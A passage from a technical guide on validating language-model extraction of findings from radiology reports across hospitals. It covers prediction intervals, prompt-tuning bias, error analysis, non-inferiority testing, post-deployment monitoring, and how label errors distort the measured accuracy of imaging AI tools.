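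Chance alone is unlikely to explain the 14-point gap between hospitals D and G, which would remain clear even if clustering within reports widened both intervals by half. The hospital mattered more than the choice of model. The eight models' overall accuracies differed by only three points, and all of them scored below 0.76 at both C and G. Llama 3.2 3B scored highest at A and F, while a Japanese text classifier scored highest at G.

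A prediction interval is the range in which the accuracy at a new hospital is expected to fall. A rough version uses only the seven scores. Their mean is 0.810 and their standard deviation, *s*, is 0.051. For *k* hospitals the interval is

mean ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*k*)

The factor *t* accounts for estimating the spread from so few hospitals. It is 2.45 for seven hospitals, compared with 1.96 for a very large number. The interval is 0.810 ± 2.45 × 0.051 × 1.07, or 0.68 to 0.94, which is about eight times as wide as the published interval for the pooled accuracy.

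### Separating real differences from chance

The seven scores differ partly because the hospitals differ and partly because each score comes from a small sample of 40 reports. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, warn against using the raw spread of results for prediction, because it overstates how much the true values vary. They write about meta-analysis, which combines results from separate studies, but the same reasoning can apply here if each hospital is treated as a study.

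A random-effects model separates real differences between hospitals from sampling error. It assumes that each hospital has its own true accuracy, that these accuracies follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ (tau), and that each measured score is the true accuracy plus sampling error. For Qwen3 4B, the variance of the seven scores is 0.00256, and the average sampling variance is 0.00033 if the sentences are independent. Subtracting leaves 0.00223, and the square root gives a τ of about 0.047. A standard method that gives larger samples more weight gives a τ of 0.045.

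Higgins and colleagues then calculate the prediction interval as

mean ± *t* × √(τ² + *SE*²)

where *SE* is the standard error of the mean. Here the weighted mean is 0.812, its standard error is 0.018, and *t* is 2.57. The interval is 0.69 to 0.94, almost the same as the rough one, because sampling error contributed little to the spread. Clustering doesn't change that much. Doubling every sampling variance moves the interval only to 0.70–0.93.

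Separating chance from real differences between hospitals matters far more for rare findings. If each hospital had only 20 positive reports and the model's true sensitivity were 0.95 everywhere, the measured sensitivities would still have a standard deviation of about 0.05. Someone using the raw spread would see large differences between hospitals that were due entirely to chance.

The same estimates show what a larger study would have gained, assuming that the mean and τ stayed as they are:

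| Design | Total reports | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 hospitals, 40 reports each | 280 | 0.69–0.94 |
| 7 hospitals, 400 reports each | 2,800 | 0.69–0.94 |
| 20 hospitals, 40 reports each | 800 | 0.72–0.91 |
| Unlimited hospitals | unlimited | 0.72–0.90 |

Ten times as many reports per hospital would hardly have changed the prediction. Adding thirteen hospitals would have improved it and required under a third as many reports in total. The last row shows the uncertainty that would remain even if the spread between hospitals were known perfectly. Predicting an eighth hospital's score more closely than that would require learning why some hospitals score lower than others.

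A team can also express the spread as the share of hospitals below a given accuracy. *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* recommends reporting the expected proportion of comparable studies whose results are large enough to matter. For Qwen3 4B, the estimates imply that roughly four in ten similar hospitals would have a true accuracy below 0.80, and roughly one in ten below 0.75. A buyer who requires a minimum accuracy may find these shares easier to use than an interval.

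### What the prediction interval assumes

The interval applies to an eighth hospital only if that hospital is similar to the other seven, in the statistical sense that nobody could say in advance whether its accuracy would be higher or lower than theirs. The seven institutions all contributed Japanese CT reports to one national database, so the interval might apply to another contributor. It wouldn't apply to a hospital that writes in German, or to one known to put "[#1]" markers in its reports.

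All 280 reports also carried the same date, so a few radiologists may have written most of an institution's 40 reports. Some of the apparent variation between hospitals could therefore be variation between individual radiologists. Because the study covers only one date, the interval also leaves out changes over time.

The calculation also assumes that hospitals' true accuracies are roughly normally distributed. Seven values are too few to check this, and the assumption fails badly for scores near 1 because accuracy can't exceed 1. A common remedy is to convert each accuracy *a* to its log-odds, ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)), compute the interval on that scale and convert back. With this change, the rough method gives 0.64 to 0.92 for the seven scores. The lower limit differs by four percentage points between the two scales, and the data can't show which scale is better.

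Even the value of *t* is partly a convention. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes the version used by Higgins and colleagues as an ad hoc adjustment for the uncertainty in τ. In *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) simulated the available methods with between 3 and 100 studies. With few studies, the coverage of the Higgins method averaged below 95%. Some newer methods did better on average, but with few studies any single interval could still cover nearly all future results or far fewer than 95% of them. So the interval 0.69–0.94 does not guarantee that 95 of the next 100 hospitals will fall inside it.

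Good results from two or three hospitals are encouraging, but they are too few to measure how much hospitals vary. Suppose the three hospitals in the running example had F1 scores of 0.94, 0.95 and 0.96. The rough method gives the fourth hospital a prediction interval of 0.90 to 1.00. If the scores had been 0.92, 0.95 and 0.98, with the same mean, the lower limit would be 0.80 and the upper limit would exceed 1. The more cautious formula of Higgins and colleagues uses a *t* of 12.7 for three hospitals, which makes the interval too wide to be useful in both cases. A team with so few hospitals should publish each score with its counts and leave out the prediction interval.

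### Why one good result doesn't validate a model

Van Calster and colleagues give three reasons why a prediction model is never simply "validated": patients differ between places, measurements differ between places, and both change over time. Their examples are models that estimate a patient's risk. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres, and every model separated malignant from benign tumours better at the cancer centres. EuroSCORE's predictions of death after heart surgery drifted away from actual death rates over time. By 2011 it predicted an average risk of 7.6% for British and Irish patients, but 2.8% of them died.

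All three reasons apply to extraction. Performance can change over time, for example, because a hospital can adopt a new report template the month after a test. For these reasons, Van Calster and colleagues call a single outside study a snapshot. They recommend testing in many places, reporting how much performance varies, and running a local test before using a model anywhere new.

Testing a model in more places does not guarantee a narrow prediction interval. One model for deaths from COVID-19 averaged a c-statistic of 0.77 across 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, but its prediction interval ran from 0.63 to 0.87. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) describes how the developers of ISARIC 4C, another COVID-19 model, tested it with internal-external cross-validation, which means leaving out each hospital or region in turn. They had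 74,944 patients in nine regions of the UK, and in contrast to the first model, the c-statistic stayed between 0.75 and 0.77 whichever region they left out.

The two results are compatible because British regions share a health service and the 16 countries don't. Each region held thousands of patients, probably from many hospitals, so differences between hospitals would largely average out. Steady regional results can therefore hide a hospital where the model does poorly. Where the data allow, the rounds should leave out the kind of unit that will use the system. The reporting guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* includes an example that leaves out general practices, using a dataset with 225 of them.

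Collins and colleagues prefer this design to holding out part of the data when a model is first built, because the final model can learn from every patient while the rounds measure how performance varies. That argument is strongest for models that need a lot of training data. A prompted extraction model needs hardly any, so a team loses little by also keeping one hospital's data untouched for a final test.

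### Scoring the same test set again and again

The usual confidence interval is valid only if the team chose its system before seeing the scores. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on the same 200 reports, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 90% on reports like these. Each score would have a standard deviation of about two points due to chance. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 94% on average. In practice, many of the prompts would fail on the same difficult reports, so their scores would be correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the best would score about 93% on average, and the team could report a three-point improvement even though all the prompts are equally accurate.

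Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) is about correcting it in benchmarks that developers reuse. The curse also exaggerates drops in accuracy between hospitals, as it probably did in the Swiss study of tumour response. If the winning prompt is also right on 90% of reports at a second hospital, its accuracy will appear to fall by three points. A larger tuning set reduces this error but doesn't remove it. With 2,000 tuning reports instead of 200, the best of the 20 prompts would still score about 91%.

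Repeated tuning can also make the prompt worse. The team may add a rule each time it sees an error, and the prompt fills up with instructions that suit one hospital's phrasing. *TextReg* (2026) describes the same problem in software that rewrites prompts automatically. The prompts often became long and full of narrow rules, and they did worse on inputs unlike those used to write them. The experiments used reasoning problems, so the size of the effect may differ for radiology reports.

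Collins and colleagues warn about a related habit in studies that split one dataset at random. If the test score is disappointing, researchers can keep re-splitting the data until the result looks good. Collins and colleagues compare this to searching for a statistically significant result, and advise splitting only once.

A team can avoid these problems by making every choice on reports outside the test set. *Generalisable prediction models for outcomes after lumbar spinal stenosis surgery* shows how to do this when leaving out one group at a time. The researchers divided Norwegian patients into five groups, one for each of the country's four regional health authorities and one for private hospitals. In each round, they tuned their machine-learning model afresh, using only the four remaining groups. A team that has already tuned on its test set can still label a new sample and report the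 score on that. It should also state how many prompts and models it tried.

### A pooled sample from several laboratories

Farias, Reckziegel and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction of clinical findings from mammography and breast ultrasound reports*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on Portuguese-language reports from Rio Grande do Sul, Brazil. One breast clinic supplied the reports, but several laboratories and radiology services had produced them, with different wording and layouts. The model recorded whether each report described cysts, nodules, calcifications or microcalcifications (tiny calcium deposits that can be an early sign of cancer), and extracted the BI-RADS category, a standard score for how suspicious a breast scan looks. On 29 test reports, the model got every BI-RADS category right. Its micro-averaged F1 for the four findings was 0.98 and its macro-average was 0.91, compared with 0.95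 and 0.72 for the people who had extracted the same findings by hand.

Farias and colleagues conclude that the prompt could work on virtually any such report in Brazilian Portuguese, "regardless of the issuing institution". They don't report results for each laboratory, or even the number of laboratories, so readers can't estimate how much accuracy varied between them. They list the small sample from a single clinic as a limitation.

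Pooling the reports could easily have hidden poor accuracy at one laboratory. Suppose the 29 reports came from five laboratories, with about six reports each, and the model made an error in one report in five at one of them. The chance of seeing no error in that laboratory's six reports would be 0.8^6, or 26%. A few reports per laboratory therefore can't show that accuracy is the same at all of them, though drawing reports from varied sources was a good choice and would probably have revealed a complete failure on a common layout.

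Farias and colleagues also used the 29 reports to compare prompts. They tried prompts with no examples, with one to five and with 15, and kept one with four, taken from separate reports. The chosen prompt was therefore scored on the same reports used to choose it. They settled the reference labels by rereading the reports on which the model and the manual extraction disagreed, so they would have missed any error that appeared in both.

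The 116 yes-or-no answers carry less information than 116 independent answers would. The model's two errors, a missed calcification and a false microcalcification, both came from one decision about one report. It called a cluster of small calcifications microcalcifications because of their size, while the specialists went by their appearance. The model got 114 of 116 answers right, with an interval of 0.94–1.00. It got all four answers right on 28 of 29 reports, with a wider interval of 0.83–0.99.

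The model's lead over the human readers in macro-averaged F1 comes almost entirely from another single report, the only one of the 29 that truly had microcalcifications. The readers missed it, so their F1 for that finding was 0. The model found it and had one false alarm, for an F1 of 0.66. This finding accounts for about 17 points of the 19-point gap. On the other three findings, the F1 averaged 0.99 for the model and 0.96 for the readers. The model's sensitivity for microcalcifications, 1 out of 1, has a confidence interval from 0.21 to 1.00.

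## Tracing a fall in accuracy, repairing it and deciding on use

Suppose the fourth hospital in the running example labels 1,000 of its own reports for pleural effusion, and the model gets 900 right, compared with about 975 at each of the other three hospitals. The team has to trace each of the 100 errors to a cause before it can decide whether to change the prompt, correct the hospital's labels or drop the model.

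### Sorting 100 errors

A reader who knows the codebook goes through the wrong answers one at a time, comparing the report, the reference label and the model's raw output. The raw output matters because error messages can be misleading. In *templar* (2026), which covers the related task of building report templates, 115 of 409 outputs from locally run models failed strict parsing, mostly because the text ended early. When a model stopped partway through one answer and started another, the software reported an invalid character, which would have led a team to look for odd symbols.

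At the fourth hospital, the reader sorts the errors like this:

| Cause | Reports | Check | Accuracy after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parse failures on markers such as "[#1]" | 45 | Remove the markers and rerun the model | 0.945 |
| Local readers don't count "stable blunting" as an effusion, but the common codebook does | 30 | Relabel under the common codebook | 0.975 |
| Misread sentences | 25 | Neither check changes the result | 0.975 |

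Only the last 25 errors show the model misunderstanding the text, and that is no more than it misread at the other three hospitals.

In a real case, the model would probably get one or two of the 45 newly readable reports wrong, since it misread 25 of the 955 it could already read. The team should rerun all 1,000 reports, because removing the markers might change other answers. Readers should also relabel a random sample of the reports the model got right.

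Some errors have two causes. If ten of the 45 unreadable reports also mention stable blunting, removing the markers exposes ten labelling disagreements, and accuracy rises only to 0.935 before relabelling. The team should therefore run the checks in the same order at every hospital.

The last step is to reweight the results to a common prevalence, which matters more for F1 than for accuracy. Suppose 50 of the fourth hospital's 1,000 reports state an effusion, and the 25 misreadings are 5 misses and 20 false alarms. F1 is then 0.78. If 200 of the 1,000 reports stated an effusion, as at the other hospitals, the same sensitivity (0.90) and specificity (0.98) would give an F1 of 0.91. The team should use 0.91 to compare hospitals, but anyone using the fourth hospital's database will be working with data whose F1 is 0.78.

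Published error reviews also trace many apparent errors to the labels. In *Data extraction from free-text stroke CT reports*, Wihl, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2025) reviewed all 80 disagreements between two readers on 2,000 labels from a Munich stroke centre. Unclear rules caused 26 and carelessness 54.

Rerunning an extraction can show that a single word caused a fall in accuracy. Radiologists at the Rotterdam memory clinic use the Dutch word "splinterinfarcten" for small, streak-like areas of dead tissue in the cerebellum. In *Automatic Extraction of Structured Information from Brain MRI Reports*, Llama 3.1 scored 66% on this field from the Dutch text but 37% after it had translated the reports into English, often translating the word as "small infarct". Adding a line to the prompt that specified the translation "splinter infarct" brought the score back to 65% and left the other fields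 unchanged.

### What each repair gains

The simplest repair for the "[#1]" problem is a line of code that deletes the markers before the model receives the report. A more general repair is to restrict the model's output to the required format. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) tested this on five small models outside radiology. The restriction raised the share of outputs that fitted the schema from between 79% and 93% to 100%. It corrected numbers written as text and values in the wrong place, but did not help when a model misunderstood the instructions.

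Restricting the output format can also make the answers worse. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) compared several formats for small models on general tasks. When the prompt only asked for JSON, 31.5% of answers were right, but only 24.5% were both right and usable. With a strict format that had room only for the answer, 99% of outputs were valid and 26.8% were right. When the models could write freely before the format was applied, every output was valid and 40.7% were right. *ExtractBench* (2026) found that the restricted modes offered by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each accept only some schemas, and that accuracy can fall on complex ones. A short, flat list of fields is therefore safer than a deeply nested schema.

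A model can also return valid but empty output, which a team would miss if it counted only parse failures. In the Rotterdam study, every output was valid JSON, but the model returned an empty answer for about 13 of the roughly 470 reports in each test, because the prompt told it to do so when a text wasn't a radiology report.

Putting the hospital's labelling rules in the prompt can repair labelling disagreements. Wihl and colleagues turned their readers' disagreements into a written guideline, with rules such as "a pre-existing occlusion counts as an occlusion", and tested GPT-4o with and without it. On 100 consecutive reports that had not been used to write the guideline, precision was 0.83 without it and 0.95 with it, while sensitivity stayed at about 0.98. The improvement came mostly from the model marking fewer findings that the readers did not count. The test reports came from the same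 hospital as those used to write the guideline, and the scores leave out findings whose wording was too uncertain to label.

Local examples help most with fields that the model finds hard. The Rotterdam team added three labelled reports to the prompt and chose them in different ways. The scores are percentages, averaged over ten random splits of 947 reports:

| Field | No examples | Three random reports | Three chosen by hand | Three with the most similar wording |
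|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of infarcts | 66 | 73 | 76 | 81 |
| Number of microbleeds | 80 | 92 | 93 | 92 |
| Splinter infarcts | 66 | 75 | 80 | 86 |
| Fazekas score | 94 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

The best method picks new examples for each report from a pool of about 470 labelled ones, but few hospitals will have such a pool. Using three hand-picked reports as the examples gave much of the gain and needed far less labelling. Accuracy on the Fazekas score hardly changed because radiologists usually state it as a number.

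Fine-tuning on local reports brings the largest gains for small models. Liu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models*, trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on four sets of reports, one from prostate MRI and three from pathology. They counted a report as correct only if every field matched the first reader's labels. Average accuracy rose from 55.8% to 90.0%, compared with 81.9% for a second reader. The model needed between 43 and 100 training reports to match the second reader, and each training run cost less than three dollars. However, a learning rate (the size of each training step) ten times too high cut accuracy to 5%.

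Larger models gain less from fine-tuning because they start higher. On the prostate MRI reports, GPT-4 scored 93.1% with a prompt alone, and the fine-tuned Llama scored 91.5%. A larger model can also label the training reports so people don't have to. The Gemma model that Mansuri and colleagues trained on GPT-4o's labels matched GPT-4o, at 0.845 to 0.850, but it also inherited GPT-4o's weakness on chronic haemorrhage, where Gemma had an F1 of 0.46 and GPT-4o 0.48.

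Fine-tuning may still be worthwhile for strong models if the labels follow a convention that isn't evident from the text. *Comparison of proprietary and fine-tuned large language models for multi-label classification* tested models on assigning billing codes to radiology reports. GPT-5 had an F1 of 11% without examples and 58% with them, while a group of locally trained models reached 70%. Most findings are much easier to name than billing codes, so a hospital should try written rules and a few examples before training a model.

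### What a hospital can claim after a repair

Once the team has read the errors, the 1,000 reports are development data. The team could write 25 new rules for the 25 misread sentences and score 1.000 on the same reports without making the system more accurate on any others. It therefore needs to test the repaired system on reports that nobody on the team has read, preferably from later months and other patients.

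The original 0.900 shows how well the system performs when a hospital installs it unchanged. A score of 0.97 on fresh reports would show how well it performs after a hospital has labelled 1,000 reports, found the causes of the system's errors and changed the prompt. Both figures are useful to a buyer, but a publication that gives only the second and says the model "works at new hospitals" is misleading, because the model was first adapted to the hospital.

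To show that adaptation works in general, a team has to write it down as a procedure and test the procedure at other held-out hospitals. For example, each hospital might label 100 reports, add its local rules to the prompt, pick three examples and then score the result on 300 other reports. The spread in scores would then show how much accuracy after adaptation varies between hospitals, including variation caused by how well different staff carry out the procedure. Liu and colleagues took a step towards this by using the same method on four kinds of report from two US centres, but no kind of report came from both centres.

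### Setting the condition for use

Before seeing the model's score, a hospital should set the minimum accuracy it needs, based on how it will use the findings. A service that calls back patients with an unexpected lung nodule needs high sensitivity, because a missed report may mean a missed cancer, while a false alarm takes someone a minute to read. A research register that nobody will recheck needs high precision.

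The minimum should apply to the lower end of the confidence interval. In the earlier example, where the model found 285 of 300 positives, the interval of 0.92 to 0.97 meets a minimum of 0.90 but not one of 0.95.

Each finding has to pass at each hospital, so even a good system will sometimes fail a test by chance. A system with a 90% chance of passing each of eight independent tests will pass all eight only 43% of the time. When one finding fails at one hospital, it makes sense to withhold that finding there and label more reports.

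Where no natural minimum exists, a hospital can compare the model with the readers who would otherwise do the work. A non-inferiority test checks whether the model is worse than they are by more than a margin fixed in advance. The model passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference (model minus readers) lies above the negative of that margin. With a margin of five percentage points, an interval from −4 to +1 passes and one from −7 to +1 fails, although the model might be equal to the readers in both cases.

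The margin should depend on how much extra error is acceptable for the intended use. Liu and colleagues instead calculated theirs from the size of each test set, so the smallest set had the most lenient margin. It was 13.5 points for 72 reports, compared with 5.9 points for 218.

### Five local models on German cancer reports

Passweg, Schwenke and colleagues (2026), in *Data Extraction From Oncology Imaging Reports by Large Language Models*, ran a preregistered non-inferiority test at the University Hospital Basel, with a margin of five percentage points. They drew 400 German-language CT, MRI and PET-CT reports at random, using 100 to develop the prompts and 300 for the test. Two people independently labelled every report, and a senior oncologist settled their disagreements. Five language models ran on the hospital's own computers. Their two main tasks were to record whether cancer had spread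 to each part of the body and to classify the response to treatment.

| | Spread of cancer: accuracy | Difference from humans (90% interval) | Response: accuracy | Difference from humans (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 98.4% | | 86.0% | |
| gpt-oss 120B | 97.6% | −0.8 (−1.3 to −0.3) | 78.3% | −7.7 (−11.6 to −3.8) |
| QwQ 32B | 97.4% | −1.0 (−1.5 to −0.5) | 73.7% | −12.3 (−16.3 to −8.4) |
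| Qwen3 32B | 97.0% | −1.4 (−2.0 to −0.8) | 72.0% | −14.0 (−18.1 to −9.9) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 95.8% | −2.6 (−3.2 to −1.9) | 65.9% | −20.1 (−24.5 to −15.8) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.7% | −2.6 (−3.3 to −1.9) | 69.3% | −16.7 (−20.9 to −12.4) |

All five models passed on the spread of cancer, and all five failed on response. Both verdicts need some qualification.

The first test was easy to pass. Only 193 of the 2,634 answers were positive, so a program that always answered "absent" would have been right 92.7% of the time and missed the margin by less than one percentage point. Llama 3.3 passed although about a third of the metastases it recorded were false. The published precision and F1 of gpt-oss imply that it found about 75% of the metastases, against about 91% for the human readers. That gap would matter to a researcher counting patients with metastases, and a margin on sensitivity would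 have shown it. Passweg and colleagues describe their margin as a threshold for deciding whether a model was worth developing further, not a limit for clinical safety.

The second test favoured the human readers because any answer they agreed on became the reference. The two readers agreed on response in 76.2% of reports, so both scored as right on all of these. If the oncologist had sided with one of them on each of the remaining reports, their average accuracy would have been 88%. Their measured accuracy of 86.0% therefore mostly reflects how often they agreed with each other.

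Two senior oncologists later reviewed the 64 response labels on which gpt-oss differed from the reference, without knowing which answer came from the model. They changed 14, and gpt-oss passed against the revised labels. But this check could only raise the model's score, because nobody reviewed the reports on which it matched the reference.

The models' weakness on response was probably still real. The best model recognised 77% of progression cases, compared with 97% for the humans. Letting the models reason in free text before filling in the fields improved all of them except gpt-oss, which did better answering directly. The study covers one hospital, so other hospitals would have to repeat the comparison with their own readers.

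### Testing again after the system goes into use

A validation result applies to one version of a system and to reports from one period, and both the system and the reports can change. Park, Suh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* that a chatbot labelled "gpt-4o" could be running any of several releases, and the provider can switch between them without notice. A hospital should therefore request a dated version. If the provider offers none, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends recording the dates of use and keeping a sample of outputs, so that the results can still be interpreted after the model is withdrawn. Mansuri and colleagues count a fixed version among the main advantages of running a model on the hospital's own computers.

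To catch changes in the system, the hospital can store 200 validated reports with their answers. After any change to the model, the prompt or the surrounding software, it reruns the system on these reports, and someone reads every answer that differs from the stored one. This check cannot detect changes in the reports themselves, so the hospital also needs to label a random sample of recent reports periodically.

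Suppose the model was right on 97% of reports when the hospital tested it, and readers label 100 new ones each quarter. If the hospital investigates whenever they find eight or more errors, it will raise a false alarm in about 1% of quarters. If accuracy has fallen to 90%, the hospital has a 79% chance of noticing in the first quarter and a 96% chance of noticing within two. A sample of 100 reports contains too few examples of a rare finding, so readers should also check some extra reports that the model marked positive.

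The hospital can look for some warning signs without labels by tracking parse failures, empty answers and the share of reports positive for each finding every week. A jump is a reason to read some reports, though it may have a cause other than extraction errors, such as a rise in pneumonia during flu season.

The following changes should trigger a new test before the hospital relies on the output again:

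- a new model version, prompt or output format
- a new report template or dictation system
- a merger with another department, or a new group of radiologists
- a periodic sample with more errors than the limit allows.

### Reporting guidelines

Two checklists list what a published validation should disclose. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* covers a paper from title to discussion, with 19 main items and 50 subitems, of which 14 items and 32 subitems apply to every study. Passweg and colleagues followed this guideline.

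MI-CLEAR-LLM, which Park and colleagues updated in 2025, concentrates on the model and how researchers used it. Its eight categories are the model's identity, how researchers accessed it, the input data, the adaptation method, prompt development, query submission, the handling of randomness and the independence of the test data. It asks for the full prompt because small changes can matter. In one radiology study, using "calculate" or "determine" in otherwise similar instructions gave substantially different results. Park and colleagues also recommend stating whether the people who adapted the model could see the test data, since they might write prompts that suit the data without copying any of it.

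Suh and colleagues reviewed 246 radiology studies and judged their reporting insufficient by checklists of this kind. The eight MI-CLEAR-LLM categories don't include results by hospital, so a team that follows the checklist still has to add them.

### Medical device rules and the EU AI Act

In both the EU and the US, whether extraction software is a medical device depends mainly on its intended use. The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its maker intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or monitoring patients. Software that labels old reports for a study is normally not covered, but software that flags a current report for a doctor to act on may well be. US law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions. One condition is that the doctor can independently review the basis for its advice, so a tool that shows the sentence behind each finding is more likely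 to qualify than one that gives only a label.

Neither law sets a minimum number of hospitals for the evidence. What a maker has to show depends on the software's intended use and risk, but validation at several hospitals is good evidence that the software works widely.

The EU's AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system or market it under their own name, from deployers, who use one. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes how the University Hospital Bonn approved a local model for its staff. The hospital had limited the system to text support without autonomous clinical decisions. Its compliance department classed the hospital as a deployer, so the emphasis was on human oversight, transparency and training, and staff had to complete a course before logging in. A deployer can become a provider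 by substantially modifying a high-risk system or by giving a system a new high-risk purpose, so a hospital that plans to fine-tune a model for patient care should settle its legal role first.

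## Using extracted findings to judge an imaging AI tool

A hospital that uses software to detect brain bleeds on CT scans needs to know how many bleeds the software finds in its own patients. Having radiologists reread tens of thousands of scans would cost too much, but they have already written a report on each one. A language model can extract "bleed: present" or "bleed: absent" from those reports, and the hospital can check the software's results against these labels.

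Radiology Partners, which has practices across the US, routinely compares extracted findings with an AI tool's output before deploying the tool, and keeps monitoring in the background once radiologists use it. Walter Wiggins, its director of clinical AI, describes the method in the Radiology Business article *How Radiology Partners is using large language models to monitor AI deployment*. He also recommends having people review cases, because a disagreement can come from the radiologist's report as well as from the tool.

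The American College of Radiology (ACR) offers hospitals a similar service through a registry. According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, a language model extracts findings from each site's reports, and the registry compares them with the imaging tool's results. Each site sees how its agreement rate compares with national benchmarks and with similar facilities. The ACR calls the extracted findings "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist annotated them.

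*Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* (Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on 332,809 head CTs from 37 Radiology Partners practices. A detector made by the company Aidoc flagged 13,569 of them as showing a bleed. Radiologists reviewed 200 of the flagged scans, and Carey's *Investigators test ChatGPT-4 Turbo for radiology AI monitoring* gives the breakdown. The extracted label confirmed the bleed in 120 cases. Of the other 80, the radiologist who wrote the report had missed a real bleed in seven, the language model had misread the report in one, and the detector was wrong in 72. The detector's precision was 60% by the extracted labels alone, and 64% with those eight bleeds counted as correct.

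The language model produced no false positives in the 79 reports that did not state a bleed. By the rule of three, its false-positive rate could still be almost 4%. Rates of 1% and 3% are both consistent with that result, but they would lead to very different conclusions about an imaging tool.

### How label errors change the tool's score

Suppose an imaging tool has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and 5% of a hospital's scans show a bleed. The extracted labels have a sensitivity of 0.95. Their specificity is 0.99 at hospital A and 0.97 at hospital B, perhaps because B's radiologists use wording that the model misreads. If the tool's errors and the label errors are independent, 10,000 scans at each hospital give these counts:

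| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with a bleed | 500 | 500 |
| Positive labels on these scans (95%) | 475 | 475 |
| Scans without a bleed | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| False positive labels on these scans (1% or 3%) | 95 | 285 |
| All positive labels | 570 | 760 |
| Correct positive labels that the tool also marks (90%) | 427.5 | 427.5 |
| False positive labels that the tool also marks (5%) | 4.75 | 14.25 |
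| Measured sensitivity | 432.25 / 570 = 0.76 | 441.75 / 760 = 0.58 |

The tool finds 90% of the bleeds at both hospitals, but it appears to miss a quarter of them at A and more than 40% at B because some scans without a bleed are labeled as having one. The tool correctly reports no bleed on 95% of those scans, and each of these correct results is counted as a missed bleed.

The tool's measured sensitivity is therefore a weighted average of its true sensitivity and its false-positive rate, where the weight on true sensitivity is the labels' precision. At hospital B the labels have a precision of 475 / 760 = 0.625, so the tool's measured sensitivity is 0.625 × 0.90 + 0.375 × 0.05 = 0.58. The labels' sensitivity matters much less. If it fell from 0.95 to 0.85 at hospital A, the tool's measured sensitivity would drop by about one percentage point.

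The tool's other scores would not reveal the problem. Its measured specificity is 0.95 at both hospitals, and its measured precision is 0.47 at A and 0.48 at B, close to the true value of 0.49.

Prevalence changes the measured sensitivity as much as the label errors do:

| Share of scans with a bleed | Label specificity 0.99 | Label specificity 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| 5% | 0.76 | 0.58 |
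| 20% | 0.87 | 0.80 |

Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, found the same pattern in simulations of 10,000 cases. At a prevalence of 10%, a perfect imaging tool had a measured sensitivity of about 53% when the labels' specificity was 90%. (The abstract gives that result for a specificity of 95%, but the formula gives 69% at that specificity.) When 90% of cases were positive, labels with a sensitivity of 90% instead cut the perfect tool's measured specificity to about 53%.

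Real labels can also change the score. Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, ran a commercial bleed detector on 29,766 head CTs from 14 hospitals. Nine language models labelled the report impressions, and the team scored the detector against four reference standards built from those labels.

| Answer key | Detector's sensitivity | Detector's precision |
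|---|---|---|
| Three best models combined | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| At least five of all nine models | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| At least four of the eight open models | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The detector marked the same 1,469 scans each time, so these figures imply that the keys contained between about 1,700 and 2,400 bleeds. Some of those were false, because the prompt did not tell the models to ignore bleeding outside the skull, and they often counted swelling or bruising of the scalp. A sensitivity near 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that the detector misses half of all bleeds. Flanders and colleagues pooled data from the 14 hospitals, so their results can't show whether the labels were worse at some hospitals than at others.

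Errors that the tool and the labels share raise the score instead, as *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* explains. Suppose the labels contain no false positives but miss 25 of the 500 bleeds, all of them faint, and the tool misses the same 25 plus 25 others. The tool then finds 450 of the 475 labeled bleeds, so its measured sensitivity is 0.95 instead of 0.90.

### Checking a sample by hand

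The most direct remedy is for a radiologist to read the images for random samples of positive and negative labels at each hospital, without seeing the labels or the tool's output. At hospital B, a random sample of 200 of the 760 positive labels would include about 125 real bleeds. The tool would have marked about 112 of them, which gives a sensitivity close to the true 0.90.

The negative labels are harder to check. Only about 25 of the 9,240 at hospital B belong to scans with a bleed, so a sample of 400 would probably contain one. The confidence interval for one in 400 corresponds to between 4 and 130 such scans in the whole group. If there were 130 and the tool had missed them all, its sensitivity would be 0.71.

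A more efficient check is to read every scan that the tool marked but that was labeled negative. Hospital B has about 480 of these, and they contain 22 or 23 of the hidden bleeds. But this check finds only bleeds that the tool marked, so the radiologist still has to read a random sample of the scans for which both the tool's result and the label were negative.

Reviewing disagreements works better for detecting change over time. An abstract on Aidoc's website, *Using a large language model for postdeployment monitoring*, covers 11,999 CT scans for clots in the lung. The extracted labels and the imaging tool disagreed on 373 of them. The tool alone reported a clot in 111 of these, and 29 triggered an alert because the radiologist had not engaged with the tool's result. Four of the 29 alerts were for real clots. When the tool's specificity fell by two to three percentage points, the number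 of disagreements doubled or tripled, which the monitoring system could detect within about three weeks.

### Correction formulas

If the hospital knows the specificity of its labels, it can calculate the tool's sensitivity without rereading every scan. One standard formula, from Staquet and colleagues, is

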